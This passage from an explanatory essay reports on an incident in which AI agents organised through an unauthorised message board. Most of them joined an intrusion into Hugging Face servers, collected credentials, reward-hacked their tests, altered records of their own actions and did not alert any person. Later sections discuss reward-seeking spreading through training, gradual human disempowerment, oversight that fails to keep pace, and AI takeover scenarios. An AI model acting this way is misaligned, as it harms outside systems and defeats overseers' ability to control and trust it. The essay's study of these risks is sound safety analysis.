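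The agents also had little reason to compete. One agent's pass took nothing from another, whereas in DeepMind's mathematics experiment an agent could lose a problem to a rival. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride on others' work, and saw only a few explicit trades of favours. Most agents helped without asking for anything in return.

### Why agents joined the intrusion, and which refused

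On the morning of 11 July, an agent showed the others how to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Over the day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the intrusion rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

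| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computer systems the agents could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the software under test reset | 25 |
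| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents were therefore still trying to pass their test, though many had no clear idea how the intrusion would help. Many also recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue with the intrusion because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

OpenAI describes some agents that saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and left the group. Others objected to particular steps. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, which it considered a form of social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But qualms rarely changed what agents did, and some agents with qualms kept attacking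 Hugging Face in a more limited way. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions.

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person. They found that three to six considered it but none did it. Some thought that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. Agents in the DeepMind experiment did file bug reports, perhaps because DeepMind had given them a place to do so.

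### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI traces the incident to four patterns of behaviour. Agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, cheated to get a better score, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

Strong evidence links the agents' use of the board to impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board, presumably because they had more time to look for alternatives.

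This kind of cheating, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, is called *reward hacking*. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them.

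OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official messaging tool. It believes that the research model generalised from this training to situations where the tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note on a shared system, perhaps as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and realise that it was not the only agent there. Over the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

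The last pattern may matter most for a group. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent paused because it thought it should not harm real systems unrelated to its task. Another agent then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly OpenAI's own. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, and they had no access to the research model. The explanations also suggest that the agents' self-organisation was less spontaneous than it first seems, because OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents. The behaviour also depended on the scaffold. In later tests, the tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products.

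Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, on OpenAI's own server and on the German wiki, so unauthorised communication was not rare. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events, which may be true of its scale.

### Whether the agents formed a collective agent

*The Hermon Moment* makes the most developed argument that something new had formed. It uses "the Board" to mean the social order the agents created, as distinct from the folders on the server. The agents' messages produced rules, roles and commitments, which agents that arrived later treated as reasons to act. One example is the volunteer that decided to "obey collective". The paper describes the Board as less than a corporate agent, because its membership kept changing and it had no settled way to make decisions, but as more than many agents that happened to act alike.

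The paper also warns against making the story too neat. Its title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before they descend to earth. The OpenAI agents swore no such oath, but within days newspapers were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind", as if the agents had merged at a particular moment. The successor did not lead the intrusion, although it would be easy to cast it as the ringleader. A story about a rogue collective can also distract from the responsibility of the people who built and supervised the agents.

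The records support the claim that the agents created rules that then constrained them, but a system can have such rules without having a goal of its own. The paper compares the Board to queues and markets, which constrain the people in them, but a queue has no goal.

The best evidence that the group had its own goal is that some agents set aside their tasks. One noted in its reasoning that it had begun with a hacking exercise and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped considering what would help them pass and were collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. None of their tasks called for this, so "gain access for the group" is a more interesting candidate for the group's goal than "pass the test".

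It is hard to attribute a system-level goal to the group, because such a goal must belong to no component. Agents on the board wrote in their own reasoning about helping the group, and coordinators assigned the work. The aim of passing the test was even more clearly the agents' own, since each agent had it before joining the board. The founder was already looking for ways to cheat before the board existed, so cutting off communication would probably have left many agents doing the same separately and less effectively.

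A goal-directed group should also find another route when something blocks its usual one. Nobody tested this deliberately, but several interruptions came close to a test. After OpenAI wiped the first board, agents had a new one within days. But new agents started it, and its founder knew of no earlier board, so a habit learned in training explains it better than a group working around the loss.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the intrusion's main coordinators were all gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply. The drop shows how much the group depended on runs that OpenAI could end. It is weaker evidence about the group's goals than what the remaining agents did next, since any agent achieves less after losing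 most of its parts. By the next day, the remaining agents had a new coordinator and were again trying to take control of OpenAI's package server, with some success, while the work on Hugging Face dwindled. They could still organise themselves, but it is hard to say whether they were pursuing the same goal by a new route or had changed goals.

Nobody had written down a proposed goal in advance, so it is easy to choose one afterwards that fits. To test the two main candidates, researchers could recreate the board in a properly sealed environment and then convince the agents that a calculated flag would pass. If passing was the agents' only goal, most of the projects should end within hours. If the agents kept gathering access, and no individual agent's reasoning explained why, the case for a collective agent would be much stronger.

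Cotra's main worry does not depend on how this is resolved. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. After the investigation she wrote, in a personal capacity, that compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents would probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed more and more of its work to the same models.

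Cotra's 50 per cent is an impression rather than a measurement, and she acknowledged that these agents had made little effort to hide from people. One reader suggested a simpler view, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful. That may be true of the July agents, but it would not make Cotra's scenario much safer, because a thousand agents that each knowingly pursue the same bad aim can do a lot of damage without a collective mind.

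OpenAI did not lose control, since it could still stop the agents. But it stopped the tests only after an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. By 25 July it had shut down all use of the research model.

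## What evolution shows about parts becoming a new individual

Every animal consists of cells whose distant ancestors were single-celled organisms. It is hard to explain what a liver does without mentioning the aim of keeping the animal alive, though no liver cell has that aim. Selection among whole bodies shaped cells to help the body survive, without anyone designing them to. If something similar happened to joined AI systems, the combined system could acquire goals that nobody gave it and that no component has.

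John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry collected the biological cases in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). A *major transition* is an evolutionary change in which formerly separate entities come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists the usual cases, which are the joining of independent genes into chromosomes, simple cells into complex ones, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. "Individual" here means only a unit that reproduces and that natural selection can favour or eliminate as a whole. An ant colony can be an individual in this sense whether or not it thinks or feels anything.

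### How separate living things became one

In a 2015 review, Stuart West and colleagues divided these transitions into two steps. First, a cooperative group forms. Then the group becomes an individual whose members do different jobs, depend on one another and have almost no conflict. Richard Michod described this as a transfer of *fitness*, the capacity to survive and reproduce, from the members to the group. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, once the transfer is complete, selection acts on the larger unit rather than on each part separately.

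Plants and animals are made of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and came from the union of two quite different microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes how unequal the result was. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Neither can now live without the other, and a mitochondrion reaches the next generation only inside a cell. Biologists call a union of unrelated partners *egalitarian*, which is misleading here because the partners ended up with unequal control.

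Multicellular bodies came from a *fraternal* transition, one that unites relatives. Cells divided and stayed together, and some later specialised. Related cells have less to gain from competing than unrelated cells do, but a clump of cells still needs a way to make new clumps.

Even relatives can come into conflict. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants for a while, and if enough of those descendants also divide faster, they form a tumour. Living things limit such conflicts in several ways. One is policing, as when honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. Another is a reproductive division of labour, in which most of an animal's cells can pass on their genes only by helping its eggs or sperm. A third is a bottleneck, in which each new body grows from a single cell.

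### Selection within groups and between them

A small example shows why these arrangements matter. Suppose some microbes, the sharers, release a substance that takes energy to make and helps every microbe nearby. The others benefit without making any.

| | At the start | One generation later | Proportion of sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 sharers in 10 | 15 sharers in 20 | 80% → 75% |
| Group B | 2 sharers in 10 | 1 sharer in 10 | 20% → 10% |
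| Both groups | 10 sharers in 20 | 16 sharers in 30 | 50% → 53.3% |

Sharing became rarer in both groups but more common overall. In group A, the sharers left 1.875 descendants each, fewer than the 2.5 left by the others. But most of the sharers lived in group A, which doubled in size while group B did not grow.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates these two effects. Let Z be the proportion of sharers in a group, and let ω be the group's growth divided by the average growth. The whole population grew by a factor of 1.5, so ω is 2/1.5 = 4/3 for group A and 1/1.5 = 2/3 for group B. Then

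change in the overall proportion = Cov(ω, Z) + E[ω ΔZ].

The first term is a covariance, which is positive when groups with more sharers grow faster. The second is the average change within the groups, with more weight on groups that grew more. Both groups started with ten members, so simple averages are enough:

Cov(ω, Z) = (4/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2)/2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.10

E[ω ΔZ] = (4/3 × (−0.05) + 2/3 × (−0.10))/2 = −0.067

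Selection between groups added 10 percentage points and selection within groups removed 6.7, which leaves a gain of 3.3.

The gain would not last if the groups just kept growing. If non-sharers keep the same advantage in group A, the proportion of sharers there falls from 75 per cent to 69 and then to 63. Sharing can persist if new groups keep forming and differ from one another, and a bottleneck makes them differ as much as possible. Suppose all ten sharers start in one group and all ten non-sharers in another, and a group's growth rises in a straight line with its proportion of sharers, as the figures for A and B suggest. The first group then grows to about 23 and the second shrinks to about 7. Sharers rise from half of the population to more than three-quarters, because the non-sharers have no sharers in their group to exploit.

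Group A grew to contain more microbes but produced no new groups. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished these two kinds of group success, growing in members and producing new groups, and argued that a major transition moves from the first towards the second. A large and growing AI system is therefore still some way from being an individual in the biologists' sense, because it would also have to produce further systems that resemble it.

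### Humans and AI as one individual

In September 2025, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked in the journal *PNAS* whether humans and AI could together become such an individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they suggest that humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information hub. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on careers, education and the choice of partners, in people training AI systems that then change people's behaviour, and in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions.

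The article's opening, reprinted in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes an AI that is spread around the world and does not replicate, but is unified in its function. It might arise through competition and economic pressure as well as design. It resembles the furniture firm's controlling layer on the scale of a society.

Rainey and Hochberg compare the joining of humans and AI to the origin of the eukaryotic cell, whose two founders probably began with a loose and perhaps hostile relationship. In an excerpt that C C (2025) posted on a science forum, they concede that the comparison is imperfect because the cell came from two lineages that each reproduced independently, whereas people built AI. In this respect, AI is more like language or agriculture.

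That concession weakens the early signs considerably. People have depended on farming for thousands of years, and it has changed what they eat, where they live and how they organise their societies. But biologists do not usually count a farmer and a wheat field as one individual. Mutual influence and dependence can therefore exist without the rest of a major transition.

Rainey and Hochberg take a calmer view of the prospect than many AI safety researchers would. Hochberg calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because although the parts lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, the result was more complex and stable forms of life. But a more stable whole may not benefit every part. The cell did very well out of its merger with a bacterium, while the bacterium lost most of its genes. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*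 (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and that they want people to steer it to preserve human agency.

### When a lineage's own product becomes part of it

Rainey's 2026 article addresses the problem that people made AI themselves. In an *autogenic transition*, a lineage produces something that later becomes part of a new individual. Most things a lineage produces never become part of a new individual. A duplicated gene may change how a cell works, but it remains part of the same cell lineage. Tools and languages change the conditions in which people live and reproduce without creating a new reproducing unit.

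Certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have become lineages of their own, passing from one animal to another and long outliving the animals in which they began. These cancers still harm their hosts, but cells that exploit their own group can also become useful. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could, under the right conditions, become part of how the group reproduced, starting new groups much as eggs start new animals.

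Rainey's test is whether the combination of old lineage and new product has offspring that resemble it. He applies this test to three configurations of humans and AI.

| Configuration | What reproduces | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems last for a long time and developers keep updating them, but the systems have no offspring | Humans | No |
| AI systems replicate and evolve by themselves, then form lasting partnerships with humans | Humans and AI, at first separately | It can, if the partners become reliably linked |
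| Children receive AI systems derived from those of their parents | Families together with their AI | Yes |

Today's large language models fit the first configuration. Retraining preserves improvements, so the models change cumulatively without having offspring in the ordinary sense. They may still affect which people thrive. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they are paired with a particular AI system. Only the humans would reproduce, but their success would depend on the AI system.

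The third configuration needs only a stable rule for passing on the AI, with no change to human genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough, and called some transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". The 2026 article is more cautious and does not predict that a transition will happen, but only sets out how people could recognise one, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

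Families are a poor place to look for an early transition because human generations are long. If each lasts 25 years, ten rounds of selection take 250 years, while AI systems already change substantially within months. Rainey's faster example is the business firm. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were all in portable AI software, someone could copy the software to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble the old one, and markets would favour the combinations of people and software that produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects that such firms would tend to hire, train and keep people who complied with the software's routines.

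He adds that having created AI would not protect people's position in the combination. Selection acting on the whole combination does not depend on which part came first, so people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. This follows only if the combination becomes the unit of selection, and no existing business is known to have done so.

### What varies, what people copy and what selects

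Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in reproductive success that depend on inherited traits. Joined AI systems have some of each.

Systems of AI components vary in their models, instructions, memory files, tools and pass marks, and in how these connect. Much of this is easy to copy exactly. Suppose a software vendor copies the furniture firm's whole system and sells it to a bed maker. The copy includes the orchestrator's instructions, its memory of good suppliers and the forecaster the firm adapted to its own sales. The bed maker inherits any preference in the memory file, such as the instruction to avoid the northern sawmill.

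Several kinds of selection then act at once. Customers renew some packages and cancel others, and managers keep the components that seem to work. Inside a running system, an orchestrator may give more tasks to workers whose results look good, even if the whole system suffers. Those workers are rather like the microbes that gain by not sharing. Training also strengthens some behaviours in a model and weakens others.

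The choice among whole packages is the most relevant to a system-level goal. Suppose the vendor tries twenty versions and copies the ones whose customers renew. In one version, the scheduler changes shifts so often that managers stop planning them by hand. Those customers find it hard to leave, so they renew, and the vendor copies that version. After several rounds, most of the surviving versions may be hard to replace, even though the vendor wanted only renewals and no component aims to keep customers dependent.

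Such a package still might not have a goal. It might only have a fixed habit that happens to keep customers, much as a moth habitually flies towards light. One test would be to have some customers keep planning shifts by hand every week. If the system found a different way to make itself indispensable to them, and did the same under several other changes, the case for a goal would be much stronger. Selection across many different customers favours this sort of flexibility more than selection in one unchanging market, where it gives little advantage.

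Selection among copies can also favour behaviour that is not best for any single copy. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider an agent that must choose between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards every copy that chose the task in 80 per cent of generations, and every copy that chose the rule in the other 20 per cent. Only the rewarded copies reproduce.

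A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule. Suppose that each successful copy leaves two descendants, and that eight generations in ten reward the task. If 80 per cent of the copies choose the task each time, the lineage grows by

(2 × 0.8)⁸ × (2 × 0.2)² ≈ 6.9

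over the ten generations. If 95 per cent choose the task, it grows only 1.7-fold, and with an even split it does not grow at all. Brennan and colleagues prove that the best long-run division always matches how often the environment rewards each choice, although each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time.

This matters for AI because thousands of copies of one agent may well face the same change at the same moment, such as a new regulation. But the result depends on all-or-nothing reproduction. If a vendor's agents all fail the new rule, the vendor can edit their instructions or restore an older version from a backup, whereas extinct animals cannot be restored this way. The model is more useful as a warning about test environments, because a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that ignore the rule. Brennan and colleagues find that later training of this kind can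 gradually undo what an agent has learned from people about conduct.

### Traits that spread during training

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, is the form of selection on AI that researchers can measure best. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation applies to it directly. The population is now the set of the model's possible answers, and each answer's ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step.

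If a trait can be read from the answer itself, such as agreement with the user, its value for a given answer stays the same however training changes the model. The second term of the equation is therefore zero, and the change in the trait's average equals its covariance with ω. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half of its answers, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that agree with the user then rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This can happen even if the developer never rewarded agreement itself, as long as the rewarded answers tended to agree with the user.

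Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the model received a reward only for a correct answer. In different training runs, the hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. It did not do so when the training hints were less accurate or absent. A hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a random guess among four options, so the model had nothing to gain from following it.

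The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the hint always decides the answer. This is good evidence that training can spread a trait nobody asked for. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for a change after each step but does not forecast the next one. They compare the effect with a breeding experiment in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears.

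Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which pressures in training make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively so that researchers can compare and test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

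Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If a developer runs 1,000 training exercises in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the exercises evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn a reward only ten times, but a general habit of pleasing the grader can still earn a reward 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate when there is enough variety, even if it is very rare at the start.

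Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in training sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3, which found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seeking in every model. Neither experiment isolated the effect of more varied training.

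None of these results shows selection creating a system-level goal. If training makes a model seek rewards, every agent running on it may do so, but that goal belongs to the individual agents. Training could act more like selection between groups if a developer rewarded a whole team for its joint result. Habits that helped the team would then spread even when they lowered an agent's own score, as sharing did in the two groups of microbes. If the developer also adjusted each agent separately, the agents might adapt to one another in ways that made sense only for the team.

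### Where the comparison breaks down

Compared with the standard biological cases, today's joined AI systems have the early features of a major transition but few of the later ones.

| Feature | Eukaryotic cell | Animal body | Joined AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Two microbes live together | Cells stay together after dividing | Firms connect components |
| Division of labour | The nucleus regulates and mitochondria supply energy | Cells form nerves, muscles, eggs and so on | Orchestrators, workers and checkers |
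| Dependence | Neither partner can live alone | Most cells soon die outside the body | Usually weak, since a model can run in many other systems |
| Little conflict | The partners reproduce together | Every body starts from one cell | Depends on instructions, checks and training |
| Reproduction as a unit | The cell divides with its mitochondria inside | Bodies produce new bodies | Rare, since firms mostly copy and replace parts |

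People design these systems and can change them deliberately, which no one could do with early cells. A vendor that notices a harmful trait can remove it from every copy at once. Suppose that half of 100 purchasing systems place orders without waiting for a person's approval. Because these systems are faster, vendors copy each of them to three new firms and each of the others to two. Selection has then raised the share that order without approval from 50 per cent to 60 per cent, or 150 of the 250 new systems. If a third of the firms that received the faster kind then restore the approval step, this deliberate change lowers the share to 40 per cent.

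This objection depends on designers paying close attention. Breeders also choose which animals reproduce, yet Belyaev's foxes developed floppy ears, which he had not selected for. Firms can correct a trait if they notice it and dislike it, but most customers may see faster orders as an improvement. Nobody is likely to look for a trait that exists only in the way several components interact.

A stronger objection is that whole systems rarely reproduce. The agents that organised themselves at OpenAI in July 2026 had roles and rules that newcomers copied, but their message board was not descended from the one that OpenAI had wiped. In an ordinary firm, the purchasing agent, the payment software and the underlying model come from different vendors and change on different schedules. A model developer may replace the model in thousands of systems in one day. A useful arrangement of parts therefore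 may not last long enough, or pass on enough of itself, for selection to improve it over many rounds. Systems sold as complete packages are more worrying in this respect than those each firm assembles for itself.

Copies of one model may cooperate less readily than the cells of one body. A liver cell helps the body because the cell's genes reach the next generation through the body's eggs or sperm. A copied agent gains nothing of this kind when another copy succeeds, and its instructions may give it a different aim. This may be why three copies of one model, given incompatible instructions in the Anthropic experiments described earlier, sabotaged one another.

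A system could become an evolutionary individual without having a mind, or even a goal in the sense used here. Plants, for example, reproduce and evolve, but many of their responses are fixed. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) discusses Rainey and Hochberg's proposal and argues that even if humans and AI together acquired some properties of an evolutionary individual, they would need further organisation to become a cognitive one.

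A system can still exercise control without reproducing. The AI that Rainey and Hochberg describe has no offspring. In Rainey's first configuration, such systems remain largely outside full evolutionary individuality but shape the conditions in which everyone else lives. The furniture firm's purchasing system could have no copies and still be too costly to switch off.

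## How people lose control step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole society, not only a single firm, could lose control to AI through many separate decisions to let a machine do what a person used to do. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step.

### Why institutions serve people

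Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions partly on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly without trying, because the institutions depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because employers need their work.

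States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Culture has depended on people too, since ideas needed human minds to spread, and an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence people gain from being needed may matter more than votes and boycotts, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

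The next premise is that AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including whatever new work appears. Firms that insist on having people check everything will be slower than firms that don't. The change can also begin before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to do most accounting in ten years, fewer of them will train as accountants now, and firms will then have more reason to automate.

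Institutions also sometimes reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Companies already test which posts keep users scrolling, and AI could run far more of these tests.

People might not feel poorer while this happens. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If output grows to 500 units and the share paid in wages falls to 20 per cent, wages rise to 100 units. Workers can buy more than before, but their share of all spending has fallen by two-thirds, and their influence over what the economy makes has fallen with it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

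Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer relied on their work. They compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because it was already a democracy. Loss of control can also spread in other directions. Rich companies can lobby for weaker rules, and a state that regulates AI-made media to protect its culture gains power over what people read.

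Kulveit and colleagues argue that if all these institutions drift away from human interests at once, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. This last step is the least certain, since people have often lost influence and later won it back. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier regimes still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, whereas a largely automated regime might survive that failure.

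### What a controlling layer would add

The argument doesn't depend on the system as a whole having a goal. People could lose influence even if the AI tools were all separate, belonged to different owners and followed their instructions perfectly, because owners and officials respond to their own incentives. The argument also doesn't depend on the patchwork AGI hypothesis, since specialised tools could replace most workers without together amounting to a general intelligence.

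A controlling layer would make the situation worse. If a bank, a hospital and a ministry use unconnected tools, a mistake in one usually stays there, and the other two can help correct it. But if the same components shape decisions in all three institutions, all three may go wrong together. Joining the tools also makes each one harder to remove.

A controlling layer with a goal of its own could also undo people's corrections. Suppose firms have replaced their human planners with AI, and a government pays them to employ planners again. Many firms would hire them back if they had replaced them only to save money. But if the joined systems were steering towards plans that no person touches, they might give the planners out-of-date figures, so that managers stopped using the planners' work. Nobody has shown a deployed system doing anything like this. People could also lose control through drift,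 without any such goal, but a goal matters because it could make a reform like this one fail rather than just cost money.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Two earlier accounts describe similar outcomes but explain them differently. In the first of two parts of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes AI greatly improving people's ability to reach goals they can measure, but helping less with goals they can't. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and a police force could eventually lower the reports by suppressing complaints. For a while, people fix such problems by choosing better measures. As the systems become more complex, this work becomes too hard for people, so they automate it, and the automated systems also pursue measurable goals. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone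 agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second part, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. They perform well in tests because good performance gives them more influence. People can no longer look for these systems themselves, so other AI systems have to, but those come from the same kind of training. This part does require goals, though they may belong to individual components. Christiano adds that the influence-seeking reasoning could run on one computer or be spread across a whole economy of interacting agents. The second case is closer to a system-level goal.

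Andrew Critch attributes this loss of control to the structure of competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) introduces the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

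Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies. In the first version, software replaces managers and later engineers, and the companies stop using banks. In the second, software replaces the engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies' transactions. In every version, the companies end up trading mostly with one another, and no government can stop them. Closing or reforming one company would change little, because competition rewards another for taking its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, adds that market structure, such as whether monopolies or unions exist, explains such outcomes better than any one firm's conduct.

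Critch advises against treating this process as an agent, even though it reaches the same end by several routes, as a system with a goal might. The criteria for a system-level goal support that advice. Every company in the story already wants to produce more, so that goal belongs to the components. No company wants to exclude humanity, but we can predict the exclusion just as well without a system-level goal, because each company replaces whoever is slower or more expensive.

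### More decisions for each reviewer

Inside one organisation, loss of control can begin with a staffing problem. Suppose the furniture firm has four managers who each spend five hours a day checking its AI system's decisions, at six minutes per decision. The share they can check is

share checked = (managers × minutes each) / (decisions × minutes per decision).

With 200 decisions a day, the share the managers can check is (4 × 300) / (200 × 6) = 1, so they check everything. If the firm expands and the system makes 2,000 decisions a day, the share falls to 0.1. The firm could hire 36 more managers to keep checking everything, but a competitor that didn't would have lower costs.

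Now suppose that one decision in a hundred is bad and that a manager who spends six minutes on each decision catches 90 per cent of the bad ones. The table compares ways of coping with the growth. Its 30 and 80 per cent figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Decisions a day | How the managers check | Bad decisions caught | Bad decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All, for six minutes each | 1.8 of 2 | 0.2 |
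| 2,000 | A random tenth, for six minutes each | 1.8 of 20 | 18.2 |
| 2,000 | All, for 36 seconds each, catching 30% | 6 of 20 | 14 |
| 2,000 | The 200 that an AI filter picks out, which include 80% of the bad ones | 14.4 of 20 | 5.6 |

With random checks, a tenfold increase in volume raises missed mistakes 91-fold, from one a week to about 18 a day. To keep missed mistakes at one a week, the system's error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 9,100. The AI filter is clearly the best of the three responses, so a sensible firm would probably buy one, and an AI system would then select which decisions people see.

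Growth of this size is already happening in some jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. More than 10 per cent of users of OpenAI's Codex ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. A 50-fold increase in output doesn't mean 50 times as many decisions, but nobody reads 50 times as much as they did seven months earlier, so researchers are reading a smaller share of what their AI produces.

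### Approval by habit

People may also check less carefully when they trust the system. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to correct it when they believed an AI system had made the error. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output *automation bias*.

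Other evidence suggests that people follow AI advice more selectively than the term implies. In a study of public-sector decisions, summarised by the website Human-AI Coevolution, participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow the advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. A person who checks an AI system can therefore catch some errors and add others.

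The best evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's own analysis of millions of interactions, published in February 2026. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, people approved 93 per cent of agents' requests for permission. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

These figures don't prove that people approve by habit. If 93 requests in every 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and the rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising generally, which may well be a better use of their attention but works only if they notice trouble in time.

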